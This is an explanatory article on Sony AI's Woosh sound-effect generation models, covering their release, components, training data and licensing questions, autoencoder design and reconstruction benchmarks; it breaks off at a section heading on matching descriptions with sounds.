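# Woosh, Sony AI's sound-effect generation model

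## What is Woosh, and what did Sony AI release?

Woosh is a family of machine-learning models that generate sound effects from a written description or a video. Sony AI, a research arm of Sony, built the models and released a public version in 2026. Given the prompt "Starting a motorcycle", Woosh generates a few seconds of matching audio. Given a clip of a man punching a trainer's padded mitts, it generates a soundtrack, with or without a written caption as a second input. Both examples come from the demo page of the developers, Hadjeres, Ferras and colleagues, where visitors can play the results next to those of other systems.

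A sound effect is a recorded or artificial sound, other than dialogue or music, used in a film, game or other production. Film and television crews treat all three as separate elements. Many effects are everyday noises, such as footsteps, rustling clothes or a squeaky door, which specialists perform and record after the shoot. This craft is called Foley, after the sound-effects artist Jack Foley. A game may play the same footstep or gunshot many times, so sound designers, who make and place the effects, need many variants of one sound.

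*SoundStager* (Yoo, Hernandez Santisteban and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for adding sound to video, divides the job into sourcing, placing, layering and mixing sounds. It also says that creators often struggle to describe a sound in words. A text-to-audio model helps only with sourcing, and only to the extent that the creator can describe the sound. A video-to-audio model also does some of the placing, since it has to time each sound to match the video.

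### Dates, authors and name

Hadjeres, Ferras and colleagues (2026) published their technical report, *Woosh*, on 2 April 2026, with links to a demo page and a code repository. Copies of the models were circulating within the month. A third party's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, also titled *Woosh*, shows a screenshot with 12 April 2026 in its file name and links to an add-on for running the models in ComfyUI, a popular program for image and audio generation. Sony AI did not publish its own announcement, *Introducing Woosh* (2026), until 18 May.

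Trade publications then covered the announcement. Mix's *Sony AI Announces SFX Generation Model* (20 May 2026) stays close to it. GamesBeat's *Sony AI releases Woosh foundation model for sound effect generation* has more new material, from an interview with two members of the team: Marc Ferras, an engineer, and Hakim Missoum, who manages strategy and partnerships.

The technical report has ten authors, all at Sony AI. One of them, Yuki Mitsufuji, also works at Sony Group Corporation, and three contributed during internships. Missoum told GamesBeat that the project began a few years ago, when the researchers were discussing what kinds of generative model had yet to be made and one of them suggested audio. According to Sony AI, the team chose the name because a woosh is one of the most common sound effects in games and film.

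Ferras also told GamesBeat that the work took a couple of years because the team had to build everything from scratch. This is truer of the whole system than of its parts. According to Hadjeres and colleagues, the generator follows the design of FLUX-Kontext, an image model from Black Forest Labs, and the component that rebuilds audio follows an existing design called VOCOS. The component that processes the prompt started as RoBERTa-Large, a language model other researchers had already trained.

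### The gap Sony AI set out to fill

Sony AI's case for making Woosh involves open weights and sampling rates. A neural network's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and a model has *open weights* when its makers publish those numbers so that other people can run it. A digital recording's *sampling rate* is how many measurements of the sound wave it stores per second. A recording can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so one made at 16 kHz, or 16,000 measurements a second, lacks everything above 8 kHz. Young listeners hear up to about 20 kHz. Speech still sounds fairly good without the missing frequencies, but breaking glass and jangling keys lose much of their character.

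Sony AI argues that most research on generating audio has gone into music or general audio, and the open tools reflect this. Hadjeres and colleagues write that most text-to-audio projects publish no weights. AudioGen and AudioLDM did, but at sampling rates of 16 kHz at most. AudioLDM 2, Stable Audio Open and TangoFlux produce better audio but target both general audio and music, and MusicGen generates only music. Woosh works at 48 kHz, and Sony AI trained its generators only for sound effects.

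Missoum put the claim more strongly in the announcement: "There's no model that really is specific to sound effects." By the end of May 2026, that was no longer true of open models. *Stable Audio 3* (2026), a paper from that month on a newer family of audio generators, describes a small model trained only for sound effects and compares it with several recent open-weight systems for the same purpose, including Woosh. Sony AI's roundup for May, *Advancing AI* (2026), lists a related project of its own, FlashFoley, an open-source model that turns a sketch into 11 seconds of stereo audio. The *MOSS-TTS Family*, a set of open models mostly for speech, also covers environmental sound effects. The technical report's narrower claim, about the older open systems it names, is easier to defend.

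### The released parts

Hadjeres and colleagues count four models because they group each generator with its fast copy. Counting the copies separately gives six. The table lists each model's size in *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a network (the weights are their values after training). The parameter count roughly indicates how much memory and computing a model needs.

| Part | What it does | Parameters |
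|---|---|---|
| Woosh-AE | Encodes audio into a shorter sequence of numbers, and turns such sequences back into audio | 221 million |
| Woosh-CLAP | Places texts and sounds in one common space; its text half feeds the prompt to the generators | 355 million (text) + 86 million (audio) |
| Woosh-Flow | Generates sound from text | 337 million |
| Woosh-DFlow | Fast copy of Woosh-Flow | 337 million |
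| Woosh-VFlow | Generates sound from video, with optional text | 413 million |
| Woosh-DVFlow | Fast copy of Woosh-VFlow | 413 million |

The fast copies are the same size as the originals, but they take less time because the network runs far fewer times for each clip. Distillation makes this possible. It is a second round of training in which a student model learns to reproduce in a few steps what its teacher does in many.

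Text-to-audio generation uses the text half of Woosh-CLAP, one generator and the decoding half of Woosh-AE, so it needs fewer than 913 million parameters in total. The generator of Stable Audio Open alone has 1,057 million. The parameter count for the video models includes the generator but leaves out Synchformer, a separate network from other researchers that has to process the video first.

Sony AI's code repository, *Woosh*, provides the weights of every model in the public version as release 1.0.0, for non-commercial use. It also includes code for running the models, a test script for each of the six, sample audio and video to try them on, and a server program that lets other software call them. The two text-to-audio models have a simple browser demo. The models can run on an ordinary processor or an Nvidia graphics card.

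AEmotionStudio's mirror of *Woosh*, a file-by-file copy of the release, has eight folders, two more than the table lists. The extra two hold text conditioners, which prepare the prompt for a generator. One works with the text-to-audio models and the other with the video-to-audio models. Generating sound requires several of the folders, since a generator cannot process a prompt or produce audio by itself.

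The folder names also clarify how long Woosh's clips can be. *Stable Audio 3* gives five seconds as the longest clip that Woosh models support. This fits the text-to-audio models, which Hadjeres and colleagues trained on five-second clips. However, the video-to-audio models in the release produce fixed eight-second clips, according to AEmotionStudio.

### From prompt to waveform

The account below explains how Woosh turns the typed prompt "Starting a motorcycle" into a five-second clip. It follows the design that Hadjeres and colleagues describe.

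1. **The text becomes numbers.** The text half of Woosh-CLAP splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of 1,024 numbers for each. Such a list is an *embedding*: a position in a space with many dimensions, where things with similar meanings lie close together. Sony AI trained Woosh-CLAP on pairs of sounds and descriptions, so that the embedding of a description lands near the embedding of the sound it describes. For generation, Woosh uses the whole series of token embeddings, taken from the text network's second-to-last layer, and does not boil the prompt down to one point.

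2. **The generator starts from noise.** Woosh does not write a sound from its beginning to its end. It fills a grid, about 500 columns by 128 rows for five seconds, with random numbers. Woosh-Flow takes in this grid together with the embeddings of the prompt and predicts in which direction, and how fast, each number should move to come closer to a real sound. A solver moves the numbers a short way in that direction, and the network predicts again. In Sony AI's tests this took around 140 runs of the network per clip with Woosh-Flow and four with Woosh-DFlow. A different random grid leads to a different clip, so one prompt can yield any number of motorcycles.

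3. **The grid becomes audio.** The finished grid is a *latent*, a compact code for a sound that nobody can listen to directly. The decoding half of Woosh-AE turns it into a kind of spectrogram. An ordinary *spectrogram* is a chart of a recording with time along one side and frequency along the other, and each point in it gives the strength of one frequency at one moment. To draw one, software cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and measures the frequencies in each. The windows in Woosh-AE last 20 milliseconds, and a new one starts every 10, which is why a second of sound takes up 100 columns. Woosh-AE also predicts the phase of each frequency, meaning where in its cycle the wave stands, because strength alone does not determine the waveform. A standard mathematical operation then converts strengths and phases into 240,000 measurements, or five seconds at 48 kHz, and the test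 script saves them as a .wav file. The sound is mono.

Using latents saves work because the generator handles the grid's 64,000 numbers instead of the waveform's 240,000, a 3.75-fold reduction. This compression is mild by the standards of the field, and Sony AI chose it to protect sound quality.

Generating sound from a text prompt does not use the Woosh-AE encoder or the Woosh-CLAP audio encoder. During training, the Woosh-AE encoder turned real recordings into latents for the generator, and the Woosh-CLAP audio encoder helped train the text encoder. Sony AI released both. Researchers can use Woosh-CLAP without a generator, for instance to search a sound library by description or to score how well a clip fits its caption.

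The process starts differently for the boxing clip. Synchformer, a model designed to detect whether sound and picture are in sync, converts the video into 24 sets of numbers per second. Woosh-VFlow takes these as input along with the noise and the prompt, if there is one. The rest of the process is the same, and the test script can save the finished sound and picture as an .mp4 file.

### Two versions of one design

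Sony AI trained two versions of this design. It trained the public version, whose weights anyone can download, mainly on open datasets, and the private version on professional sound libraries that the company licensed, including Pro Sound Effects and BOOM. Sony AI has not released the private version's weights, but Hadjeres and colleagues have posted samples from it online (a coffee grinder, a kayak paddle in water), and GamesBeat reports that companies can license it.

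## What were the public and private versions trained on?

Not all of the public version's training data is open. The table shows what Hadjeres and colleagues used for it, model by model.

| Dataset | Size | Where the sound comes from | Used to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freesound | 370,000 recordings | Uploads to a sound-sharing site | Woosh-AE, Woosh-CLAP, Woosh-Flow |
| AudioCaps | 48,000 clips | YouTube, by way of AudioSet | Woosh-AE, Woosh-CLAP, Woosh-Flow |
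| WavCaps (AudioSet part only) | 99,000 clips | YouTube, by way of AudioSet | Woosh-AE, Woosh-CLAP, Woosh-Flow |
| VCTK | 44,000 samples | Speech recorded for research | Woosh-AE |
| Wapy | 100,000 sounds | Sony AI's own synthesis software | Woosh-AE |
| Internal music | 78,000 songs | Commercially licensed pop music | Woosh-AE |
| VGGSound | 183,000 video clips | YouTube | Woosh-VFlow, Woosh-DVFlow |
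| OGameData250k | 226,000 video clips | Game footage, mainly from YouTube | Woosh-VFlow |

Woosh-CLAP and the generators need sounds paired with a description or a video. Woosh-AE only encodes and reconstructs sound, so it can learn from any audio, and Sony AI trained it on the widest mix of sounds.

### Recordings from Freesound

The public text-to-audio generator was trained on 517,000 recordings, 370,000 of them from Freesound. *SonicCaps* (2026), a paper on describing sounds in words, calls Freesound a community-driven repository for artists and audio researchers. People upload recordings, describe them and choose a Creative Commons licence, a standard permission for others to reuse a work.

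Sony AI used Freesound recordings under three licences: CC0, under which the uploader gives up all rights; CC-BY, which requires credit; and Sampling+, an older licence that lets people rework a sound into something new. It left out recordings whose licence rules out commercial use. It kept the uploaders' descriptions as captions.

A Freesound licence is valid only if the uploader had the right to grant it, and anyone can upload a song that belongs to someone else. Stable Audio 3 also used Freesound recordings under the same three licences, and its developers checked for this problem. *Stable Audio 3* reports that they ran an automatic tagger over the recordings and sent any with at least 30 seconds of detected music to an outside company that detects copyrighted material. They removed whatever the company identified, which left 266,324 recordings under CC0, 194,840 under CC-BY and 11,454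 under Sampling+. The paper links to a page of attributions.

Hadjeres and colleagues describe no such check and give no breakdown by licence or list of recordings, so an uploader cannot tell from the technical report whether Woosh was trained on their work. Sony AI may have screened the data without writing about it. The Stable Audio 3 check has a gap that matters more for sound effects than for music, because a tagger that detects music would probably not flag a gunshot copied from a commercial effects library.

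### Captioned clips from YouTube

AudioCaps and the part of WavCaps that Sony AI used both take their audio from AudioSet, Google's collection of about two million ten-second excerpts from YouTube videos. Each excerpt is labeled with one or more of 527 kinds of sound. Gemmeke wrote in *AudioSet*, the message announcing the dataset, that the team built it by "mining YouTube" for videos likely to contain a given sound and then having crowdworkers check them.

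Google distributes labels and numerical features computed from the sound, but not the audio itself. The labels come in text files, where each line gives a video's YouTube ID, a start time, an end time and the labels for that segment. One line labels seconds 420 to 430 of a video "Keys jangling" and "Car". Google releases all this under CC BY 4.0, which allows any use, including commercial use, with credit. But Google can license only its own list and features. The people who made the videos keep the rights to the recordings, and a developer who wants the audio has to get it from YouTube or from someone else's copy.

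The two captioned datasets, AudioCaps and WavCaps, have their own terms, which don't change who owns the underlying recordings. *SAO-Instruct* (2025), a paper on editing audio through written instructions, says that AudioCaps is under the MIT License, which permits almost any use, and that WavCaps is available for academic use.

The captions differ in quality. Crowdworkers wrote the ones in AudioCaps. *CoNeTTE* (2023), a paper on automatic audio captioning, reports that ChatGPT wrote the captions for the AudioSet part of WavCaps, turning each clip's labels into a sentence. These captions read naturally but contain no reliable detail beyond the labels. One might mention keys and a car, for example, but not whether the car was moving.

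Sound quality is another weakness. Hadjeres and colleagues give the sampling rate of both datasets as 32 kHz, so the clips contain nothing above 16 kHz, but Woosh can produce frequencies up to 24 kHz. This means 147,000 of the public generator's 517,000 training recordings, or 28%, contain nothing in the top third of Woosh's range. Most of the Freesound recordings have a sampling rate of 44.1 kHz or more and supply much of the missing high-frequency sound.

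### Video clips

The two video datasets also come from YouTube. For *VGG-Sound* (2020), Chen, Xie and colleagues at the University of Oxford listed 600 kinds of sound, searched YouTube for each one and downloaded more than a million videos. They used image-recognition software to find frames that showed the source of the sound, such as a dog for barking, and cut a ten-second clip around each. They then used a sound classifier to remove clips dominated by speech or music. The final dataset has about 200,000 clips in 309 classes.

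Chen and colleagues, who wanted to train software to recognise everyday sounds, chose sounds for their list that occur in real life, "as opposed to artificial sound effects". One of the two video datasets used to train a sound-effects model therefore left out artificial effects by design. The group shares the dataset under CC BY 4.0, and the copyright remains with the owners of the videos.

OGameData250k is part of a larger collection that Che, He and colleagues built for *GameGen-X* (2024), a model that generates video of open-world games. They gathered 32,000 YouTube videos covering more than 150 games and recorded some footage from games they had bought. Reviewers removed videos with menus or other on-screen controls, and software cut the rest into clips of up to 16 seconds.

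The terms of this collection contradict each other. Che and colleagues put it under CC BY 4.0, which permits commercial use, but they also write that the data is for research only and that users must agree not to exploit any part of it commercially. They share only the YouTube IDs, and they say that copyright stays with the original owners and that their practice complies with YouTube's policies.

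Sony AI seems to have kept many game clips that contain only music. *SoundReactor* (2025), a paper on generating sound for video as it plays, used the same dataset and found 230,000 of the original 250,000 clips still available. It reports removing by hand every clip with only background music, which left 94,000 for training and 3,830 for testing. Hadjeres and colleagues used the same test clips but report 226,000 for training, almost exactly 230,000 minus the test set, so they probably skipped the music filter. They did replace the original captions, which described the picture, with machine-written descriptions of the sound.

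### The parts of the public version that are not open

Sony AI trained the public Woosh-AE on two collections that nobody outside the company can obtain. One is the 78,000 commercially licensed songs, used both as finished mixes and as separate tracks for single instruments or voices. The other is Wapy, the set of synthetic sounds. Each sound mixes one to three artificial signals, and each signal has up to 20 component frequencies and a randomly wandering pitch. Sony AI made Wapy to cover the whole range of frequencies in training, hoping to reduce distortion. VCTK, the speech collection, is open.

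Hadjeres and colleagues write elsewhere in the technical report that they used "no commercial sound data" to train the public Woosh-AE. By this they probably mean no commercial sound-effect libraries, since their list of training data includes the songs. Read literally, the statement is wrong, and so is the announcement's statement that the public version was trained on openly available datasets.

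Nobody outside Sony AI can retrain the public Woosh-AE on the same data. But the public Woosh-CLAP and Woosh-Flow used only the three open sets of captioned sounds, and Sony AI released the Woosh-AE weights, so another team could use the existing encoder and train a new generator on the same kinds of data.

A team using the same datasets would still not have identical data, because datasets made of links shrink as people delete videos or make them private. *Contrastive Audio-Visual Masked Autoencoder* (2022) reports downloading 1,772,023 of AudioSet's roughly two million training clips. *Semantic Noise Reduction via Teacher-Guided Dual-Path Audio-Visual Representation Learning* (2026) reports that about 350,000 clips were unavailable. AudioCaps originally had 51,308 clips, according to *CoNeTTE*, and Sony AI used 48,000.

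### The licensed libraries

Sony AI licensed sound libraries for the private version, including Pro Sound Effects and BOOM. Together, the libraries hold about 1 million recordings and 5,500 hours of audio, an average of about 20 seconds per recording. Missoum and Ferras told GamesBeat that the team collected no sounds itself and had legal permission to use the libraries.

Sony AI trained the private Woosh-CLAP and Woosh-Flow only on these libraries. It trained the private Woosh-AE on the speech, the synthetic sounds and the songs as well. Both versions of Woosh-CLAP started from networks that other researchers had trained on large and varied collections of text and audio. The private version therefore depends partly on data outside the libraries, though its generator was never trained directly on that data.

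A recording in a professional library usually contains one sound, made deliberately under controlled conditions. Sony AI's examples are a closing door and a cat meowing in three different registers. Public recordings tend to capture whole scenes, with several sources at once and unintended noise. Sound designers build scenes by layering separate sounds, so a footstep with traffic behind it is of little use to them unless the scene needs that traffic.

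The prompts on the two demo pages give an idea of the contrast. For the public version, Hadjeres and colleagues chose "An engine humming and brakes squealing" and "A crowd applauds". The private version's page includes prompts for a timpani being struck while the player uses the pitch pedal, and for someone cranking a pencil sharpener with no pencil inside.

Professional libraries also describe sounds differently, in captions that Hadjeres and colleagues found terse and full of keywords, technical terms and abbreviations. To take an invented example, a label might read "DOOR WOOD CLOSE INT", where most people would type "a wooden door closing indoors". A model trained only on such labels could struggle with the sentence. Sony AI therefore had a large language model write longer alternative descriptions, closer to ordinary language. The technical report does not name the language model or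 say how anyone checked its output. Hadjeres and colleagues believe that the differences in recordings and captions largely explain why the two versions do well on different tests.

### Licensed libraries and "scraped public data"

In its announcement, Sony AI acknowledges that sound professionals worry about losing work to tools like Woosh. It presents its decision to train on licensed libraries "rather than scraped public data" as one sign that it wants to support them. Scraping means using software to collect material from websites in bulk, usually without asking its creators.

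The contrast is fair for the private text-to-audio generator but not for the public one, which is the version the announcement was about. More than a quarter of the recordings used to train the public text-to-audio generator come from YouTube videos that Google's researchers had mined, and YouTube is also the main source of the video clips. Using lists that other researchers had compiled did not give Sony AI permission from the people who made the videos. Freesound is a better case because its uploaders chose to let others reuse their work, although some did so long before anyone could train a sound generator on it.

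The game footage is the hardest part of the training data to reconcile with the announcement. The sound in a gameplay video is mostly the game's own soundtrack, made by professional sound designers. Woosh-VFlow was trained on 226,000 clips of such footage, and Hadjeres and colleagues mention no licence from the studios. They describe only one version of the video-to-audio models, so there is no counterpart trained on licensed video.

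None of this shows that Sony AI broke the law. Copyright rules on training differ between countries, and some, including the United Kingdom, allow researchers to copy works for non-commercial computer analysis. Sony AI has limited the released weights to non-commercial use. Whether the people who recorded the licensed library sounds agreed to AI training, or receive any of the money, depends on their contracts with the library companies, which Sony AI does not discuss.

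### The two test sets

Hadjeres and colleagues tested Woosh-AE, Woosh-CLAP and the text-to-audio generators on one public and one private set of sounds. The public set, AudioCaps-Test, has 950 AudioSet clips with captions by crowdworkers. The training data included WavCaps, which also draws on AudioSet, so the same clip could have been in both training and testing. Sony AI therefore removed the WavCaps clips that overlap with AudioCaps. Removing the overlap reduces the AudioSet part of WavCaps from 108,000 clips to 99,000, according to *About datasets subsets* in the documentation for the aac-datasets software package.

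The private set, InternalSFX, has 5,000 recordings from A Sound Effect, another commercial source of studio-quality effects. Sony AI did not train on these recordings. Most are single sounds made for productions, with detailed but short captions.

AudioCaps-Test favours the public version because it has the same origin and caption style as part of the public training data, while InternalSFX favours the private version because it resembles the private libraries, although it comes from a different supplier. Other researchers can repeat the tests on AudioCaps-Test but have no access to InternalSFX. AudioCaps-Test is also a poor check on Woosh's 48 kHz output, one of the model's selling points, because the AudioCaps recordings contain nothing above 16 kHz.

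## How does Woosh compress a sound and rebuild it?

Sony AI trained Woosh-AE's encoder and decoder together to make the decoder's output match the original recording as closely as possible. Every sound Woosh generates comes from this decoder, so its accuracy limits how good a generated clip can be.

### From waveform to latent

The encoder starts with the *short-time Fourier transform* (STFT), the fixed calculation behind ordinary spectrograms. Each 20-millisecond window holds 960 measurements of the wave, enough to separate 481 frequencies, one every 50 Hz from 0 to 24,000 Hz. For each frequency, the transform gives a phase and a *magnitude*, or strength.

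This step turns 48,000 measurements a second into about 96,000 magnitudes and phases, because each window overlaps the next by half and the transform covers every moment twice. It therefore doesn't compress the sound, but it loses no information and cuts the number of time steps from 48,000 a second to 100.

The compression comes from a stack of eight *ConvNeXt* blocks, a type of network layer first designed for image recognition. *Vocos* (Siuzdak, 2023) used these blocks to build a *vocoder*, a program that turns a compact description of a sound, usually speech, into a waveform. Sony AI uses them in both halves of Woosh-AE. Each block first combines a frame (one time step) with its neighbours, handling each of the frame's 2,048 features separately. It then mixes the features within the frame, expanding them to 3,072 numbers and shrinking them back to 2,048. Finally, it adds the result to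 its own input, so it only has to learn a correction to that input.

The encoder reduces each frame to the latent's 128 numbers. Many audio compressors then round each frame to the nearest entries in a fixed list to save space. Woosh-AE skips the rounding because its generator needs numbers it can change gradually.

### Why phase is hard to predict

The decoder runs eight more ConvNeXt blocks and must recover a magnitude and a phase for each of the 481 frequencies. Phase is harder to recover than magnitude because it is an angle, and angles wrap around. 359° and 1° are only two degrees apart, but they are far apart as numbers. A network that predicts their average, 180°, is 179° away from both, which is nearly the largest possible error.

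Phase also changes quickly. A steady 1,000 Hz tone completes exactly 10 cycles between the start of one window and the start of the next, so its phase stays the same. A 1,025 Hz tone sounds similar and has similar magnitudes, but it completes 10.25 cycles, so its phase shifts by a quarter turn from each window to the next.

Siuzdak solved the wrapping problem by letting the network output any number and taking its cosine and sine, which together mark a point on a circle. Values just above and just below a full turn then land next to each other. A variant that predicted the angle directly scored 3.57 on PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality, compared with 3.70 for Siuzdak's method.

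Woosh-AE reaches the circle in another way. For each frequency, the decoder predicts a magnitude value *m* and a pair of coordinates, *x′* and *y′*, which engineers call the real and imaginary parts. It then *normalises* the pair, dividing both by the point's distance from the centre:

x = x′ / √(x′² + y′²)

y = y′ / √(x′² + y′²)

If the network outputs 3 and 4, the distance is 5, the normalised pair is 0.6 and 0.8, and the phase is about 53°. Outputs of 30 and 40 would give the same phase, so the pair determines only the phase. The strength comes from *m*, which the decoder makes positive with the softplus function, ln(1 + eᵐ). The final value for each frequency is softplus(m) × (x + jy), where j is the square root of −1. Hadjeres and colleagues write that this method worked better than cosine and sine in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures.

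An inverse transform then turns every frame into 20 milliseconds of sound and adds up the overlapping pieces. Many other decoders build the waveform through several learned steps that each raise the number of measurements per second. These steps take time and can add false tones, known as aliasing. Siuzdak found that Vocos was more than ten times as fast as vocoders of that kind. Listeners rated its speech 3.62 out of 5 for naturalness, about the same as the best rival, BigVGAN, at 3.64.

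### How Sony AI trained it

Sony AI converted all the training audio to 48 kHz and trained Woosh-AE on random one-second excerpts. The finished model can process recordings of any length, because its layers apply the same local calculation at every point in time. Training minimised a *loss*, a number that measures how far the rebuilt excerpt is from the original:

total loss = 15 × spectral loss + adversarial loss + 2 × feature-matching loss

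The recipe closely follows the one Kumar, Seetharaman and colleagues developed for a codec at the audio-software company Descript (*High-Fidelity Audio Compression with Improved RVQGAN*, 2023). A *codec* is a program that compresses audio for storage or transmission and then restores it.

The spectral loss compares mel spectrograms of the two sounds. A *mel spectrogram* groups frequencies into bands that are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly in line with human hearing. Short windows show when a twig snaps but blur the pitch, and long windows do the opposite, so the loss adds up the differences for seven window lengths, from 32 measurements (0.7 milliseconds) to 2,048 (43 milliseconds). The number of bands rises with the window length, from 5 to 320. Kumar and colleagues found that using the same number of bands for every window length left holes in the spectrograms, and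 that very short windows improved the reconstruction of sudden sounds. Very short windows should therefore help with sound effects, many of which are sudden.

Mel spectrograms leave out phase, so the spectral loss does little to correct phase errors directly. The adversarial loss partly compensates for this. It uses *discriminators*, networks trained to distinguish original recordings from rebuilt ones, while the autoencoder is trained to make the two indistinguishable. Training pushes a discriminator's output, D, towards 1 for an original and −1 for a rebuilt sound. The autoencoder's adversarial loss is (D(rebuilt) − 1)², which reaches zero when the discriminator gives the rebuilt sound a score of 1, the target for an original.

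Woosh-AE was trained against eight discriminators. Five receive the waveform arranged in rows of 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11 measurements, which exposes errors in repeating patterns. The other three receive STFTs, including phase, with windows of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 measurements, and each splits the frequency range into five bands. Kumar and colleagues report that giving discriminators the phase improved how well their codec reproduced it, and that splitting the frequency range slightly improved the high frequencies.

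The feature-matching loss compares the discriminators' internal activity for the original and the rebuilt sound. This gives the autoencoder more detailed feedback than a single score does.

All three weights come from the Descript codec. The raw losses differ in size, so these weights do not make the spectral loss 15 times as important as the adversarial loss. The weight of 15 is a rescaled version of the 45 used in earlier work.

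When Kumar and colleagues trained their model on recordings with different original sampling rates, it often failed to rebuild anything above a certain frequency, which matched the average original rate. They fixed this by including recordings with a full range of frequencies in every training batch. Sony AI's training data for the public version also included recordings with no high frequencies, and its synthetic dataset, Wapy, may have served a similar purpose to Kumar's full-range recordings.

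### How much it compresses

Woosh-AE turns the 48,000 measurements in a second of audio into 12,800 numbers, a ratio of 3.75. The autoencoders in Stability AI's two open models compress far more. *Stable Audio Open* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent with 64 numbers per frame and 21.5 frames a second. *Stable Audio 3* reports that the newer model uses 256 numbers per frame but only about 10.8 frames a second. Both models take in stereo recordings, so their ratios in the table count both channels.

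| Autoencoder | Channels | Numbers per frame | Frames per second | Numbers per second | Frames in five seconds | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woosh-AE | 1 | 128 | 100 | 12,800 | 500 | 3.75 |
| Stable Audio Open | 2 | 64 | 21.5 | about 1,380 | 108 | 64 |
| Stable Audio 3 | 2 | 256 | 10.8 | about 2,760 | 54 | 32 |

Marc Ferras was most likely referring to Woosh-AE's compression ratio of 3.75 when he told GamesBeat that "our audio encoder compresses maybe three or four times the audio that others do." Taken literally, the remark means that Woosh-AE compresses more than its rivals, but the same article says the team used less compression than usual.

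Woosh's output is mono because Woosh-AE handles only one channel. A user could encode a stereo recording by running each channel through Woosh-AE separately, as Evans and colleagues did when they tested Descript's codec. This would not make the generator stereo, because running it twice on the same prompt would produce two different sounds instead of matching left and right channels.

### How accurately it rebuilds sounds

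Hadjeres and colleagues compared both versions of Woosh-AE with Stable Audio Open's autoencoder and two codecs, Descript and Encodec. They used each system to encode and rebuild the recordings in AudioCaps-Test and InternalSFX, then measured the results in three ways.

The mel distance is the average difference between the mel spectrograms of the original and rebuilt sounds. The STFT distance is the same measure for ordinary spectrograms, and lower is better for both. The third measure, SI-SDR, compares the waveforms after correcting for differences in volume, and higher is better.

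| Model | AudioCaps: mel | AudioCaps: STFT | AudioCaps: SI-SDR | InternalSFX: mel | InternalSFX: STFT | InternalSFX: SI-SDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woosh-AE, public | 0.032 | 1.18 | 20.79 dB | 0.021 | 0.272 | 12.70 dB |
| Woosh-AE, private | 0.074 | 1.25 | 22.52 dB | 0.024 | 0.288 | 16.03 dB |
| Descript | 0.150 | 1.44 | 9.69 dB | 0.081 | 0.376 | 7.29 dB |
| Stable Audio Open | 0.217 | 1.55 | −0.08 dB | 0.121 | 0.462 | −2.92 dB |
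| Encodec | 0.266 | 2.00 | 7.79 dB | 0.161 | 0.784 | 5.22 dB |

SI-SDR is measured in decibels. At 10 dB, the error has a tenth of the sound's energy, and at 20 dB it has a hundredth. On AudioCaps, the error therefore has about 0.8% of the sound's energy for the public version, 0.6% for the private version and 11% for Descript. On InternalSFX, the figures are 5.4%, 2.5% and 19%, in the same order.

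Stable Audio Open's score of about zero means that the error has as much energy as the sound. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the result sounds bad, because SI-SDR penalises differences that nobody can hear. For example, delaying a 1,000 Hz tone by a quarter of a millisecond would leave it sounding the same but give it the worst possible score. Hadjeres and colleagues suspect that the measure is unreliable for Stable Audio Open. Stable Audio Open's developers also found a low score on AudioCaps, −0.93 dB.

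Another reason for caution is that a better SI-SDR may not mean a higher rating from listeners. In *SAME*, a paper on the autoencoder in Stable Audio 3, Parker, Evans and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to rate rebuilt music from 0 to 100. The small version of SAME had a better SI-SDR than Stable Audio Open's autoencoder (9.6 dB against 6.2) but a lower average rating (66 against 73). This is only weak evidence, because the panel was small and the ratings varied widely.

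Hadjeres and colleagues report no listening test of Woosh-AE, but visitors to their demo page can compare three recordings with reconstructions by Stable Audio Open and both versions of Woosh-AE. Woosh-AE also has the lowest mel and STFT distances on both test sets, so the case for its accuracy doesn't depend on SI-SDR.

Training on professional libraries made no clear overall difference to how well Woosh-AE rebuilds sound. The private version has the better SI-SDR on both sets, while the public version has better (lower) spectral distances on both, even on the professional recordings. The text of the technical report attributes the mel distance of 0.021 on InternalSFX to the private version. This seems to be a mistake, since Wizwand's *Audio Reconstruction on InternalSFX (test)*, which lists the same results by model, shows that figure for the public version.

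### Is the comparison fair?

Woosh-AE should score better on these tests because it compresses sound much less. It stores about nine times as many numbers per second as Stable Audio Open's autoencoder, which also has to fit a second channel into its latent. Hadjeres and colleagues point out this difference themselves and write that the results "need to be put into perspective." Evans and colleagues had already found that autoencoders with fewer frames per second generally rebuild sound less well, and they warned that scores at different frame rates are not strictly comparable.

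Woosh-AE also compresses sound much less than the codecs do. Hadjeres and colleagues ran Descript at 16 kilobits a second. Woosh-AE's latents, stored at 16 bits per number, would take about 205 kilobits a second, nearly 13 times as much. Woosh-AE is the largest model in the test, with 221 million parameters. Stable Audio Open's autoencoder has 156 million, Descript has 76 million and Encodec has 19 million.

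The tests show that Woosh-AE is accurate, but not whether its design is better than the others. That would require a comparison at equal compression, preferably with newer autoencoders. One candidate is εar-VAE, an open autoencoder from 2025. In the music tests by Parker and colleagues, it scored 12.0 dB on SI-SDR, well above Stable Audio Open's 6.2 dB, while using about twice as many numbers per second.

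High accuracy also means more computation for the generator. Woosh-Flow relates every audio frame to every other, so it processes 250,000 pairs of frames for a five-second clip, compared with about 2,900 pairs for Stable Audio 3's 54 frames. For two minutes of sound, the longest clip that Stable Audio 3's small sound-effects model can generate, Woosh would need 12,000 frames, while Stable Audio 3 needs about 1,300. This may be one reason Sony AI trained Woosh-Flow on such short clips, although the technical report does not explain the choice.

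Long sequences can also be harder to generate well. Parker and colleagues trained five experimental autoencoders, then trained a music generator on the latents of each. One autoencoder produced 43 frames a second with 64 numbers per frame. The other four produced 10.8 frames a second with 256 numbers per frame, which gives the same total. The 43-frame autoencoder rebuilt music most accurately. But the generator trained on its latents produced output further from real music (a distance of 0.724) than three of the other four generators did (0.576 to 0.651).

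The remaining autoencoder did worst, at 1.061. It used a simplified method of constraining the latents and had none of the extra losses that Parker and colleagues designed to make latents easier to generate. The training formula for Woosh-AE also lacks such losses and includes only terms for faithful reconstruction.

The experiment used music and short training runs, and none of its autoencoders compressed as little as Woosh-AE, so it cannot show how much Sony AI's choice hurts Woosh. A direct test would be to train Woosh-Flow on more compressed latents, but Hadjeres and colleagues describe no such version.

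## How does Woosh turn a written description into a sound?

Woosh-Flow relies on the text half of Woosh-CLAP to turn a prompt into embeddings for generating sound. Sony AI trained that half on captioned recordings in addition to its text training. Stable Audio 3 uses an ordinary language model for this step, but a model trained only on text has no direct information about how a thud differs from a clang.

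### Matching descriptions with sounds

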